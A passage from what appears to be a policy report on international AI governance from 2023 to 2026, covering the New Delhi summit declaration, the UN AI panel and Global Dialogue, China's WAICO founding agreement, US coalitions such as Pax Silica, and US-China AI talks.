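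The full text, published by NewsX (2026), consists largely of governments "taking note" of schemes to share AI tools, training materials and research. The word "voluntary" appears ten times and "safety" does not appear. IAPS points out that the text also does not mention frontier AI, though some executives at the summit predicted human-level AI or early superintelligence within a few years.

Companies also made new commitments, but only to publish anonymous data on how people use their systems and to test those systems in more languages. Mark Brakel of the Future of Life Institute said that people had discussed loss of control and national security in the corridors "with greater urgency than ever", but that none of this reached the official outcome (Nolan, 2026, *India's AI Impact Summit closes with the New Delhi Declaration*).

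The summit still gave some attention to safety. Yoshua Bengio, the Canadian computer scientist, presented the second International AI Safety Report there, which discusses tests for dangerous capabilities and "if-then" commitments, under which a company takes a set precaution if its model reaches a set level of danger. The scientific work that began at Bletchley has continued, but governments have stopped tying their declarations to it.

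On 20 February, the day before India released the declaration, Michael Kratsios, head of the American delegation, told the summit, "We totally reject global governance of AI." He also advised other countries against joining international efforts that were "either purely symbolic or a sacrifice of national self-determination" (Kratsios, 2026, *Remarks by Director Michael Kratsios at the India AI Impact Summit*). The United States then endorsed the declaration, which itself seems purely symbolic.

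Brookings suggests that Washington rejects binding rules and new governing bodies but may be open to voluntary cooperation. This is right but incomplete, because the United States has also rejected voluntary texts. It did not sign the Paris statement, and earlier in February 2026 it refused to endorse the principles for military AI at the A Coruña REAIM summit. Something else about the New Delhi text must have made it acceptable.

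The United States most likely signed the New Delhi declaration because of its content. In Paris, the signatories had reaffirmed their commitment to two planned UN bodies on AI and had mentioned gender equality, market concentration and sustainability. In New Delhi, they named no UN body and instead stressed national sovereignty and "industry-led voluntary measures". Kratsios had complained in his speech about "ideological, risk-focused obsessions, such as climate or equity", and the New Delhi text contained little of that kind beyond some mild language on energy efficiency.

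The United States also had a commercial reason to support the host's main document. Kratsios had come to offer American chips, models and finance to countries that wanted "sovereign" AI, and rejecting the document could have hurt that effort. The United States signed a separate AI declaration with India on the same day as his speech.

Negotiators had settled the wording before Kratsios spoke. The Council of the EU's *AI Impact Summit Declaration* (2026), a draft dated 10 February, is nearly identical to the final version. India delayed the release by a day to attract more signatures, according to the Khaleej Times' *Global summit calls for 'secure, trustworthy and robust AI'* (2026), and evidently did not need to change the text to get them. The draft was already a revision, so earlier versions may have been stronger. It is unclear which governments asked for "voluntary" to appear so often.

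Britain's decision to sign the New Delhi text is as puzzling as America's. The text is even less clear about global governance than the Paris one, and on security it calls mainly for deeper understanding. Either Britain had lowered its standards in a year, or the reasons it gave for refusing to sign in Paris were incomplete.

### Whether thinner texts drew more signatures

| Text | Endorsers | United States | China | Treatment of the most severe risks |
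|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bletchley Declaration, 2023 | 28 countries and the EU | Yes | Yes | Recognises possible catastrophe; promises joint study |
| Seoul Declaration, 2024 | 10 countries and the EU | Yes | No | Supports safety institutes and notes the companies' commitments |
| Seoul Ministerial Statement, 2024 | 27 countries and the EU | Yes | No | Describes dangerous capabilities; plans thresholds |
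| Paris statement, 2025 | 58 countries, the EU and the African Union Commission | No | Yes | Praises the earlier summits |
| New Delhi Declaration, 2026 | 91 countries and organisations | Yes | Yes | None |

Governments seem to have gained signatures by saying less, but the summits also grew. Only 28 countries went to Bletchley, and all of them signed. Paris and New Delhi are the fairest comparison because each had participants from more than 100 countries. Paris drew 58 national signatures and New Delhi at least 86. This supports the idea that a text that says less is easier to sign, although India's extra day of canvassing must have helped.

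Of the five texts, the Seoul statement was the most detailed on dangerous capabilities, yet it drew only one country fewer than Bletchley, so detail did not deter most governments in 2024. But China was one of the few countries missing, and its absence matters more than the total because two countries dominate the technology.

In 2023, the United States and China both signed the Bletchley Declaration, which warned of catastrophe, but by 2026 they could agree only on the New Delhi Declaration, which left the subject out. If the New Delhi Declaration were scored by strictness times coverage, like the rules in the earlier example of ten states, it would get zero despite its many signatures, because it requires nothing. The computer scientist Stuart Russell was more generous, telling AFP that the commitments were "not completely inconsequential" and that countries should build binding ones on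 them.

### How the United Nations bodies began

The UN offered a different kind of common venue, because every country already belongs to it. In September 2024 an advisory body to the Secretary-General recommended a scientific panel on AI and a regular policy discussion that could draw on the panel's work. The same month, UN members committed to both in the Global Digital Compact, a non-binding agreement on digital technology.

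Spain and Costa Rica led the negotiations over the details, which took most of a year. The result was Resolution 79/325, which the General Assembly adopted by consensus on 26 August 2025. It created two bodies:

- The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI has 40 members, who serve in a personal capacity for three years. They summarise existing research on the technology's opportunities, risks and effects in an annual report.
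- The Global Dialogue on AI Governance is a yearly meeting of governments, companies, researchers and campaign groups. Its purpose, in the words of the mandate quoted in Digital Watch's *Global Dialogue on AI Governance inaugural meeting*, is to "discuss international cooperation, share best practices and lessons learned".

Neither body can impose rules. Governments also kept military uses of AI out of the arrangement, as CSIS's *What the UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance Reveals* notes.

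The United States could have demanded a vote in August 2025 but did not. That same day, it called for a vote on a routine text about cooperation with a group of former Soviet states and was the only country to oppose it, according to the United Nations' *General Assembly Takes Action on Drafts on Security Council Equitable Representation*. Four weeks later, Kratsios told the Security Council that the United States rejected "centralized control and global governance" of AI. The United States then stayed away from the launch of the Dialogue in New York, though Microsoft and Meta took part.

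### The vote of February 2026

The General Assembly could also have appointed the panel's 40 members without a vote, but this time the United States asked for one. The Assembly approved the list by 117 votes to 2, with Paraguay joining the United States in opposition and Tunisia and Ukraine abstaining. The other 72 member states recorded no vote.

The United Nations' *General Assembly Appoints Artificial Intelligence Panel, Names Joint Inspection Unit Members* records the reasons that governments gave:

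| Government or group | Position | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| United States | Against | The two bodies are a "significant overreach of the UN's mandate and competence" |
| Paraguay | Against | None recorded |
| Ukraine | Abstained | The Russian nominee had close links to Russian state institutions, including a bank |
| Group of 77 and China | In favour | Developing countries need a fair part in governing AI |
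| European Union | In favour | The panel is welcome, but must be excellent and independent |
| United Kingdom | In favour | The panel can earn trust by publishing its working methods |

The American delegate wanted the UN to concentrate on peace, human rights and humanitarian aid. She said it should not "regulate or stifle" technologies that "will determine economic and strategic competition in the twenty-first century". Her first point is a reasonable argument about the UN's purpose. Her fear of regulation is harder to understand, since the panel can only write reports, but she may have been thinking of what the panel's work could lead to. The UN's scientific assessments of climate change came before a treaty, and a government that wants no treaty on AI might prefer to stop the process early.

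Few of America's allies shared this worry. Canada, Australia, Israel and South Korea all associated themselves with the European Union's statement welcoming the panel.

### What the first Dialogue produced

The first Dialogue took place in Geneva on 6 and 7 July 2026. The United Nations' *Global Dialogue on AI Governance* reports that 163 countries sent delegations, although Tanner and colleagues describe it as the first international AI forum to include all 193 UN members. More than 60 ministers attended, according to CADE's *UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance Co-Chairs' Summary finally published*.

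The United States attended after all, but sent a White House adviser, Katie Strickland, rather than a minister. *The First UN Global AI Dialogue* (Richardson, 2026), a participant's account, reports that Strickland spoke about wider adoption of AI and urged governments to treat industry as a full partner. The European Union's representative warned against a race to the bottom. China's ambassador, Jia Guide, called the UN the "main channel" for governing AI and put most emphasis on helping poorer countries build their own abilities, according to the Chinese Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *China's Permanent Representative to the United Nations Office at Geneva* (2026). He added that countries should be free to choose AI products without having to take sides, a clear reference to American pressure.

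The panel presented its first report, which estimated that the United States had about 75% of the computing power in the world's 500 largest AI supercomputers and China had about 15%. It also found that the length of software tasks AI agents can handle was doubling every four to seven months, while reliable ways of controlling those agents were developing more slowly. The panel's chairs, Bengio and the journalist Maria Ressa, made no policy recommendations because they thought doing so would politicise its evidence.

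The written outcome was a summary by the meeting's two chairs, the ambassadors of El Salvador and Estonia. The UN Innovation Network's *UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance* lists the four points on which they saw views converging:

- AI has great promise as well as wide-ranging effects that governments must weigh.
- Gaps in computing power, skills and infrastructure decide which countries benefit.
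- Developers and governments must protect human rights, and especially children, at every stage.
- No government or company can govern AI alone.

Few, if any, governments would disagree with any of these. There was no negotiated text, and no country promised to do anything.

In the consultations before the meeting, only governments ranked building capacity first, while most other groups put safety first. The United States was therefore not the only government to move the subject away from safety. Many developing countries worry more about missing out on AI than about losing control of it, and India's summit had already reflected this.

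The Dialogue will next meet in New York in May 2027, and its present mandate provides for no sessions after that. Tanner and colleagues summarise a July meeting at which experts doubted that the General Assembly would achieve much unless the United States and China cooperated on specific problems, such as how to respond to incidents involving models that anyone can download.

### Why the American record is not forum shopping

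American conduct meets part of the test for forum shopping. The summits and the UN bodies covered overlapping subjects, and the United States endorsed the New Delhi text a little more than a week after voting against the UN panel. But endorsing that text did not weaken a stricter process, because nobody was negotiating stricter rules at the UN or at any of the summits.

The United States did not reject every common venue. It sent an adviser to Geneva, and in June 2026 Jacob Helberg, a senior State Department official, mentioned possible coordination with other countries on cyberattacks, threats to infrastructure and deepfakes. Nextgov's *US opposes global AI standards but sees value coordinating on 'real-world harms'* (2026) reported that Helberg was still "highly skeptical of supranational bodies in the business of governance", and the administration had not decided what to do.

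In February 2026, the United States rejected concrete principles for military AI in A Coruña, opposed a UN panel that can only write reports, and endorsed a summit declaration that created no specific duties or new governing body. It seems willing to join international forums as long as they cannot constrain it now or develop into bodies that might. This behavior is closer to unilateral action than to forum shopping, and offering Washington a different venue would not change it.

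Rivalry with China is part of the explanation. In its 2025 AI Action Plan, the administration complained that Chinese companies had influenced international standards, and made it a goal to counter China in international bodies. But a government worried mainly about Chinese influence would have good reason to stay and compete for votes. CSIS observes that Kratsios chose to minimise the role of these bodies instead, which leaves more room for China. President Trump has also withdrawn the United States from several international organisations unrelated to AI, so a general dislike of international bodies probably explains as much as the race does.

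### What China's support has cost it

China's record looks much more cooperative. It signed at Bletchley, Paris and New Delhi, backed the resolution that created the UN bodies and voted for the panel. CSIS attributes this partly to self-interest, because rules made by international consensus would reduce American influence and siding with developing countries earns China goodwill. At the Security Council in September 2025, a Chinese vice foreign minister criticised "artificially imposed technological barriers", meaning the American chip controls.

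So far this support has required almost no concessions from China. The UN bodies cannot inspect a Chinese laboratory or limit a Chinese model, and they do not discuss military AI. China also asked the panel to treat capacity building as a "core issue", which places no burden on its own developers. China did not sign the documents that dealt most directly with testing and dangerous thresholds, which came from the second day at Bletchley and from Seoul.

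China has been more guarded about UN texts that come closer to its weapons. It abstained on resolutions on autonomous weapons even though those were not binding either, which suggests that its enthusiasm for the UN fades when a subject involves its own forces.

None of this proves that China is insincere, since no government has had the chance to offer support that required it to give anything up. The European Union gave up nothing by voting for the panel either. A proposal to give outsiders some power to check the work of Chinese developers would better test China's sincerity, but no government has put one to the UN. China has called the UN the main channel for governing AI, which at least makes it more awkward for China to bypass the organisation. Jia made that statement in Geneva less than two weeks before China launched WAICO in Shanghai.

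## China's new AI organisation and the coalitions led by the United States, 2023 to 2026

WAICO grew out of principles that China published in 2023. Since then, the United States has moved from coalitions that wrote AI principles to ones that secure chips and sell American systems. Each power now has groupings that suit its interests, and none of them requires its members to develop AI more safely.

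### From the 2023 Initiative to the Shanghai signing

Xi Jinping announced the Global AI Governance Initiative in October 2023, two weeks before the Bletchley summit, at a forum for countries in China's Belt and Road infrastructure programme. In this short statement of principles, China called for every country to have an equal right to develop AI, whatever its size or social system, and for AI to remain under human control. It opposed exclusive groups that hold other countries back and supported talks within the United Nations on a new institution to govern AI.

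For a while the two powers could still support each other's resolutions. In 2024 the UN General Assembly adopted two without a vote: an American-led one on trustworthy AI in March, and a Chinese-led one on helping poorer countries build their own AI abilities in July.

The tone had changed by July 2025. On 23 July the Trump administration published its AI Action Plan, which called for winning the race. Three days later, at the annual World Artificial Intelligence Conference in Shanghai, Premier Li Qiang proposed WAICO and China released a thirteen-point Global AI Governance Action Plan. The Chinese plan's principles included safety and controllability, but Guey and colleagues judge that it mainly emphasised sovereignty, development and openness. CGTN (2026), a Chinese state broadcaster, presented the WAICO proposal as a response to calls from the "Global South" (roughly, the developing countries)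 to close the digital technology gap. Outlook Business' *What's 'World AI Cooperation Organization' Launched by China to Counter Western Dominance* described it as a counterweight to Western rule-making that would also offer training, research partnerships and shared open-source models.

In the 2023 Initiative, China supported talks on an institution inside the UN framework. Li instead proposed WAICO, an independent organisation with its headquarters in Shanghai.

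China spent the next year recruiting members. In June 2026, officials were still inviting all parties to join, according to Fudan University's *China Steps Up Preparations for World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization* (2026). On 16 July, representatives of 29 countries signed the founding agreement. *Signing Ceremony of the Agreement on the Establishment of the World Artificial* (2026), from China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, records that UN Secretary-General António Guterres attended the ceremony.

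### Signatures, ratifications and entry into force

Eight more countries signed at the end of July, bringing the total to 37. Dominica signed on the 30th, and Brunei, Georgia, Iran, Sudan, Tanzania, Togo and Vietnam on the 31st, according to CCTV News' *又有多国签署《关于成立世界人工智能合作组织的协定》* (2026). By 9 November the Chinese foreign ministry counted 38 founding members, according to Yicai's *外交部：中国率先批准《关于成立世界人工智能合作组织的协定》体现真诚意愿和坚定承诺* (2026).

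SESEC's *After the World Data Organization, China Unveils WAICO for Global AI Cooperation*, from a European project that follows Chinese standards policy, lists WAICO's first 37 countries: 16 in Asia (including Russia), 13 in Africa, five in Latin America and the Caribbean, and three in Europe. It also cites a Chinese estimate that they cover nearly half of the world's land and people. Ordinary estimates put the population share closer to 40%, and China alone accounts for more than a third of the group's population.

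"Founding member" is so far only a diplomatic title. The agreement enters into force after three ratifications, according to Konstantinos Magliveras, a professor of international law who has published an article-by-article account of it. China's legislature ratified it on 6 November, in a decision reproduced in Beijing Daily's *全国人民代表大会常务委员会关于批准《关于成立世界人工智能合作组织的协定》的决定* (2026). Russia's government accepted it in a decree published on 18 November and told its foreign ministry to notify China, according to Sputnik's *俄罗斯政府已批准关于成立世界人工智能合作组织的协定* (2026).

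These were the only two approvals known by early December, so the agreement was probably one short of entering into force, though a small country's approval might have attracted little press coverage.

WAICO could easily start work before the Council of Europe's AI treaty takes effect, even though the treaty opened for signature almost two years earlier. At the end of June 2026, the treaty still needed four more ratifications. WAICO's lower threshold explains part of the difference. Ratification is also easier when a treaty does not require changes to domestic law.

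### What the founding agreement provides

Article 2 gives WAICO four purposes: to make AI available to everyone, expand cooperation in a fair and non-discriminatory environment, narrow the gap in access to AI, and address risks together while promoting safe and trustworthy systems. Article 3 limits WAICO to civilian AI, so like the Council of Europe's treaty and the new UN bodies, it does not cover autonomous weapons.

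Article 3 gives WAICO mostly practical functions. It is to match members that need technology with members that can supply it, support training and joint research, and encourage open-source development. It is also to align members' AI strategies, governance rules and technical standards, and to promote "convergence with the process within the U.N. framework".

Any state may apply to join. The agreement sets no political or technical conditions, but the Council, WAICO's decision-making body, must approve each application. The Council elects a chairperson at its annual plenary session, and a Secretariat carries out its decisions. The Council can also set up working groups and, as SESEC notes, admit any non-member state or intergovernmental organisation as an observer. A government could therefore observe WAICO's work without endorsing the organisation.

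The Council decides by consensus. If members cannot reach one "after every effort has been exhausted", a two-thirds majority of those present and voting is enough, provided that at least two-thirds of all members attend. Magliveras calculates that if all 29 original signatories joined, any 13 could carry a decision, and that with only three members a single vote would do. Both figures are too low, because two-thirds of 20 is 13.3 and 13 votes fall short of it. Rounding up gives these results when nobody abstains:

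| Members | Needed for a meeting | Votes to pass if only that many attend | Votes to pass if everyone attends |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| 29 | 20 | 14 | 20 |
| 38 | 26 | 18 | 26 |

Abstentions could lower these numbers. Many international bodies do not count an abstaining state as "voting". If WAICO's Council does the same, one vote could carry a decision if only two members met and the other abstained, though that would be much rarer than the situation Magliveras describes.

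His underlying worry is sound. If the agreement took effect with only China, Russia and one other state, any two of them could outvote the third. The Council also has to adopt rules of procedure and financial regulations and set the scale of members' contributions, and a handful of early members could do all this before most signatories had ratified. The founders may prefer to wait for more members, but Magliveras describes no rule that requires them to.

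Once most signatories have joined, China will have no formal veto. In a full meeting of 38 members, it would take 13 votes to defeat a proposal, so China would need 12 other states to vote with it. The CCW gives every member a veto. WAICO's founders evidently did not want to do the same, perhaps because they expected to have the majority.

Money may give China more influence than its vote. Under Article 9, members pay annual contributions on a scale based on the Universal Postal Union's, a UN agency with ten contribution classes plus one for the least developed countries. The Council may also consider members' ability to pay. WAICO can also accept money from governments, companies and individuals, and earn revenue from its projects. The Council must approve outside contributions, which must not distort WAICO's purposes, but a Chinese cloud company could still fund a training programme built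 around its own products if enough members saw no harm in it.

A member that wants to leave must give at least a year's notice and still owes any unpaid dues. Leaving the Council of Europe's AI treaty takes only three months, although that treaty imposes far more obligations on its parties.

### What WAICO can require of its members

The agreement legally binds states to run an organisation together. According to Magliveras, members accept almost no specific obligations apart from paying contributions. They do not have to test models, report accidents, admit inspectors or stop any kind of development.

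Magliveras suggests that WAICO might one day issue legally binding principles or guidelines without another treaty. This seems doubtful because an international organisation has only the powers its members give it, and aligning standards and building consensus fall well short of a power to make law. WAICO could still draft rules for its members to adopt voluntarily, or host negotiations on a separate treaty.

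He also imagines WAICO's work as a central part of a legal instrument drafted by the UN's scientific panel on AI. This is unlikely too, because the panel only summarises research. It is much more plausible that China will use WAICO to influence discussions at the UN, a suggestion he takes from Arindrajit Basu of the Carnegie Endowment. Members could agree on a position in Shanghai and then defend it together in New York. However, WAICO's 38 votes would not be enough to control the General Assembly. If all 193 UN members voted on a question that needed a two-thirds majority, it would take 65 votes to block it, so WAICO's members would need the support of many other developing countries.

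### WAICO among fifteen AI bodies

In June 2026, a month before the signing, Guey and colleagues compared WAICO's proposed design with fourteen other AI instruments and institutions. They recorded who could join each one, how developed its organisational structure was and which principles it emphasised. Four of the five researchers work at Tsinghua University in Beijing.

To summarise a body's principles, they scored the emphasis it places on each one as 0, 0.5 or 1, and then calculated

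orientation = (sovereignty + development + openness) − (rights + safety).

A positive score means that sovereignty and development dominate, and a negative one that rights and safety do. Some of the results were:

| Body | Orientation | Openness of membership (0 to 1) | Emphasis on development (0 to 2) |
|---|---|---|---|
| WAICO, as proposed | +2.0 | 1.00 | 2 |
| China's 2023 Initiative | +1.5 | 1.00 | 2 |
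| UNESCO's recommendation on AI ethics | +1.0 | 1.00 | 2 |
| UN Dialogue and scientific panel | 0.0 | 1.00 | 2 |
| Global Partnership on AI | −1.0 | 0.50 | 1 |
| Council of Europe treaty | −1.5 | 0.40 | 0 |
| EU AI Act | −2.0 | 0.33 | 0 |

Guey and colleagues conclude that no existing organisation combined membership open to all states, regardless of their values, with an agenda built around development. Only China's own 2023 Initiative, a declaration, had these features.

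The UN bodies and UNESCO, the UN's agency for education, science and culture, are just as open as WAICO and get the same score for development. The main difference is that they put more weight on human rights. The scores therefore support a narrower conclusion, that WAICO is new mainly in offering poorer countries help with less attention to rights.

The formula is also slightly unbalanced because it adds three principles and subtracts two, so a body that fully emphasised all five would score +1, not zero. The EU AI Act is at one end of the scale, and WAICO is one point short of the other. The researchers based the scores on their own judgement of public documents, and they acknowledge that they had not formally tested whether other people would give the same scores.

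They also scored each body's machinery from 0 to 5, giving it a point for each of the five criteria in the table below that it met. WAICO got 1, which put it in joint last place. The agreement has since overtaken that score:

| Criterion | Provided for in the agreement | Situation by November 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Public charter | Yes | Signed, probably not yet in force |
| Secretariat | Yes | WAICO was still finalising its leadership in August |
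| Budget | Sources of money, but no amounts | The Council has yet to set contributions |
| Voting rules | Yes | Untested |
| Defined membership | Yes | 38 signatories, two known approvals |

WAICO now scores 4 on paper, the same as the OECD principles and the Council of Europe's treaty, or 5 if its funding rules count as a budget. It would score much lower if only the parts already operating counted. The score also does not measure how much a body can demand of its members, so a well-staffed organisation with clear voting rules and no power over them could get full marks.

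The study made three predictions so that others could check it later. The first was that most members would be developing countries outside the Western-led bodies. This has held up, as none of the 37 states on SESEC's list belongs to the OECD, the G7 or the European Union. The second was that there would be no political condition for joining, and the agreement contains none. The third was that few WAICO members would also belong to the Global Partnership on AI. Three of the 37 do: Brazil, Senegal and Serbia.

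All three results fit the study's prediction that WAICO will mainly be a place for developing countries to coordinate ("a caucus with an address"). But they would fit just as well if WAICO were a rival to the Western bodies, since a rival would also recruit states outside those bodies. How the members use the organisation should show which interpretation is right.

### Pax Silica and the American AI Exports Program

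Under President Biden, the United States led coalitions that wrote voluntary principles, such as the group behind its declaration on military AI and the network of safety institutes. The second Trump administration has focused mostly on two ventures of a different kind.

In December 2025 the State Department launched Pax Silica, a coalition named after the Latin word for peace and silica, the raw material of silicon chips. Australia, Britain, Israel, Japan, Singapore, South Korea and the United States signed its declaration at the first meeting, and Qatar, the United Arab Emirates and India joined over the next two months. The Netherlands, whose company ASML makes the machines that produce the most advanced chips, took part in the first meeting but did not sign at the time.

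Members promise to cooperate across the AI supply chain, from minerals and energy to chips, data centres and models. They want to depend less on suppliers that could cut them off, which in practice mostly means China, and to keep sensitive technology from unfriendly countries. The declaration creates no legal duties and does not limit how members develop AI.

The American AI Exports Program promotes sales of American AI abroad. President Trump created it by executive order on 23 July 2025, the day his administration published its AI Action Plan. Groups of companies propose complete packages, including chips, data storage, models and applications for uses such as health care or farming, and name the countries they want to sell to. The government chooses which proposals to support and can help with loans, guarantees and diplomacy. One declared aim is to make other countries less dependent on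 AI from America's adversaries.

| | WAICO | Pax Silica | American AI Exports Program |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who takes part | States that the Council admits | Governments that sign the declaration | Groups of companies; foreign countries are the customers |
| Size | 38 signatories by November 2026 | At least ten governments by the end of February 2026 | Varies with the packages chosen |
| Legal form | Treaty | Non-binding declaration | Presidential order |
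| Main commitments | Pay contributions, cooperate on civilian AI | Secure supply chains, protect technology | Obey export controls, keep systems secure |
| Safety rules for developers | None so far | None | None beyond security |

The export programme comes closest to having a safety rule, since each package must include measures to secure its models and systems. Those measures protect against theft and tampering, but the programme does not require anyone to check whether a model could help a terrorist, or to withhold it if it could.

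WAICO's platform for matching supply with demand resembles this programme. A health ministry in Kenya could look for a Chinese open-source model and some training through WAICO, or buy an American package with a loan guarantee, and neither offer would require Kenya to adopt a safety law.

Competition for customers may make it harder for the United States or China to demand safety conditions. Suppose the American system is worth 10 to Kenya and the Chinese one 8, and that meeting a set of safety conditions would reduce the value of either by 3. If only the United States attaches the conditions, its offer falls to 7 and Kenya buys from China. If both attach them, the offers are worth 7 and 5, so Kenya buys the American system with the conditions. In this invented example, each supplier might leave out conditions that both would accept. A large enough lead in quality would remove the problem.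 If the American system were worth 12, Kenya would choose it even if only the United States attached the conditions.

Pax Silica's members could go further, because they control technology that most other countries need. The rich countries that moved patents into the trade talks had similar leverage and used it to get binding rules. The United States has so far used its control of chips to slow China down and win customers, and has not asked for safety commitments in return.

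### The case that WAICO evades stricter rules

Critics of WAICO can reasonably argue that its design lets a government that joins present itself as a responsible participant in AI governance without changing any laws at home. When other countries press that government to accept tests or outside checks, it can reply that it already cooperates through WAICO. Because WAICO covers only civilian AI, nobody there will ask the government about its weapons.

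China's change of venue adds to the suspicion. In 2023 it supported talks on an institution within the UN, where no country controls the headquarters or the agenda. In 2025 it proposed its own organisation. Beijing may have concluded that the UN was too slow, but it will also have more influence over an organisation that it founded and hosts.

This influence may matter most in technical standards. SESEC, which compares WAICO to the Belt and Road programme, notes that most members have limited technical capabilities and asks whether they will adopt Chinese-led standards in practice. If dozens of countries built their systems to these standards, anyone later negotiating a stricter global treaty would have to work around them. Chinese standards for generative AI also include political requirements, which could spread with the technology.

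WAICO does not yet meet the test for forum shopping as a threat to binding rules. China chose a venue closer to its declared preferences than the others available, but the move must also weaken a stricter process, and it is difficult to name one that it has weakened. The UN's Dialogue and panel cannot bind anyone, and China remains active in both. Most of WAICO's signatories had no stricter treaty on civilian AI to avoid, because states that had not negotiated the Council of Europe's treaty could not yet join it.

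Georgia is an exception because it signed both agreements. It signed the Council of Europe's treaty in September 2024, according to the Dutch government's Treaty Database, and WAICO's agreement in July 2026. Nothing prevents it from carrying out both. If Georgia never ratified the European treaty and gave its WAICO membership as the reason, that would be the first real evidence of evasion. It would be stronger evidence if WAICO members voted as a bloc to defeat stricter rules at the UN.

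By the same test, Pax Silica is not forum shopping either, because it deals with supply, not AI rules. It still hinders shared rules, though less visibly, because each government has a limited number of people who understand AI. Diplomats who might have worked on safety standards with allies now spend their time on minerals and data centres.

### The case that it serves states left out

WAICO's supporters point out that rich countries designed most of the earlier bodies for themselves. In the study by Guey and colleagues, none of the eight Western and like-minded bodies puts development at the centre of its agenda, while six of the other seven bodies do. Of the 13 African countries on SESEC's list, only Senegal belongs to the Global Partnership on AI, which defines itself by its members' shared democratic values.

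This gap is real, and joining WAICO is an understandable response to it. A country with few data centres and hardly any AI researchers gains little from a code of conduct for companies that build the most advanced models, but it may gain a good deal from trained staff, cheaper computing power and a free model that works in its own languages. WAICO also gives each member a vote in the body that decides on its programmes, whereas customers of the American export programme get no such vote.

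WAICO gives China a permanent way to distribute technology to poorer countries, and the UN's new AI bodies have none to distribute. These countries did not need a new organisation for open membership or a development agenda, because the UN already offers both. Guterres's presence at the signing suggests that the UN hoped to work with WAICO, or at least saw no advantage in opposing it.

It is unclear how much help will follow. The agreement does not commit any member to paying for data centres, which cost more than training courses and shared models. If the money comes mainly from Chinese companies, members may get useful technology but become dependent on them. American packages carry a similar risk, since a country that relies on them could lose access when the United States changes its export rules.

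### Why states join one, both or neither

Governments have mostly explained their choices in bland terms. *Ethiopia Joins World AI Cooperation Organization as Founding Member* (Addamah, 2026) reports that Ethiopia's technology ministry linked the country's membership of WAICO to its commitment to AI and to stronger partnerships in the digital sector. In *Development under control* (SB News), a Belarusian state newspaper called WAICO a step towards fair control of AI for human safety.

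Russian accounts come closer to describing a rivalry. *Более 25 стран договорились о создании организации по сотрудничеству в сфере ИИ* (2026), in the Russian government's newspaper Rossiyskaya Gazeta, lists among WAICO's aims preventing a digital inequality that the AI race could make worse. According to Kazakov's *Принято соглашение о создании Всемирной организации сотрудничества по ИИ* (2026), Russia's foreign ministry has also described AI as a further area for cooperation between Moscow and Beijing. Sanctions prevent Russia from buying the best American chips, and the Council of Europe has expelled it, so it gives up very little by choosing China's organisation.

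None of the ten early members of Pax Silica is among WAICO's 37 signatories. The two groups do different things, so a country could in theory belong to both, but governments seem to see them as rival camps. The split does not simply follow wealth or older alliances. India and the United Arab Emirates chose Pax Silica although both belong to BRICS, the group of emerging economies that also includes Brazil, Russia and China. Some observers regard WAICO as an offshoot of BRICS. India is trying to build a chip industry and has a long-running border dispute with China, while the Emirates need American chips for their large data centres. These interests probably mattered more than any view about how the world should govern AI.

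Other governments take part in, or are seeking to join, bodies on both sides. Brazil, Senegal and Serbia belong to both WAICO and the Global Partnership on AI, and Serbia hosted the partnership's ministers in December 2024. Indonesia signed WAICO's agreement while applying to join the OECD. Joining several bodies that have few requirements makes sense for a country that wants investment from everyone. This would become awkward only if one body began to require something that another forbade.

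Most countries have signed up to neither WAICO nor Pax Silica. Magliveras argues that the European Union would not be interested in WAICO, if only because it already has mandatory rules of its own. This cannot be the whole reason, because WAICO's agreement would not require the EU or its members to relax those rules. More likely, they do not want to endorse an organisation led by China. A 2025 editorial in *Nature* urged other countries to engage with China on AI governance. Observer status in WAICO would let European governments do so with little downside, and see whether its working groups were writing standards or arranging sales.

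## Direct talks between the United States and China, 2023 to 2026

WAICO has no American member and Pax Silica has no Chinese one, so neither group can settle anything between the two leading AI powers. The two governments have also dealt with each other directly. In November 2023 Presidents Joe Biden and Xi Jinping agreed, at a meeting near San Francisco, to open government talks on AI. Five main meetings have followed, none of which produced a signed AI agreement:

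| Meeting | American account | Chinese account | Form |
|---|---|---|---|
| Geneva, May 2024 | Raised the misuse of AI, including by China | Objected to American technology restrictions | Separate statements |
| Lima, November 2024 | Humans must control the decision to use nuclear weapons | The same | Matching written statements |
| Beijing, May 2026 | A planned "protocol" to keep advanced models from criminals | Government talks on AI | Officials' remarks afterwards |
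| Washington, September 2026 | A dialogue and a channel for incidents | The same, under a different name | Matching written statements |
| Shenzhen, November 2026 | Guardrails; humans involved in military decisions | Coordination on safety risks; AI under human control | American points only spoken |

### Geneva and Lima, 2024

Officials from the two countries met in Geneva on 14 May 2024. The National Security Council and the State Department led the American delegation, and several ministries supported the Chinese one. Geopolitechs' *China Announces New U.S.-China AI Dialogue After Trump Visit* suggests that Beijing saw the talks mainly as a way to steady the whole relationship, while Washington wanted a specialised discussion of risks. Their statements afterwards fit this reading. The Americans had complained about China's misuse of AI, the Chinese had complained about American restrictions,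 and neither side reported an agreement.

That August, in a press release about talks between senior officials, China indicated that a second round of the intergovernmental dialogue would follow, according to Geopolitechs' *China and the US agreed to hold the 2nd intergovernmental dialogue*. That round did not take place under Biden. In *Beijing and Washington Can Build AI Safety Despite Mutual Distrust*, Xiao (2026), deputy director of a security research centre at Tsinghua University, calls it remarkable that the two governments then went more than two years without an official conversation on AI.

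Biden and Xi achieved more in Lima on 16 November 2024, two months before Biden left office. In separate accounts of the meeting, both governments wrote that humans should keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons and that militaries should develop AI prudently. *U.S.-China AI Cooperation Under Trump 2.0* (Werbach, 2025) describes this as a signed agreement, but the wording comes from those separate accounts.

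The commitment is narrow. It would still be met if an AI system wrongly reported incoming missiles and advised a president to fire back within ten minutes, and the president gave the order, because a human would have made the decision. The statement required nothing new of the United States, whose 2022 nuclear policy already required human involvement. It mattered more for China, which had not previously made such a public commitment. The Center for International Security and Strategy's *The 13th China–U.S. Dialogue on Artificial Intelligence and International Security Successfully Held* records that unofficial experts have since used the statement as a starting point for discussing AI and nuclear weapons.

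### Beijing, May 2026

Donald Trump and Xi discussed AI in Beijing in May 2026. A Chinese foreign ministry spokesperson later said that the two leaders had agreed that their governments would hold talks on AI, according to Xinhua's *China, U.S. agree on intergovernmental dialogue on AI* (2026). US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent described a more specific aim, a "protocol" to keep hackers and criminal groups away from advanced models, according to Dawat Media 24's *Beijing calls for deeper US–China cooperation on AI governance*.

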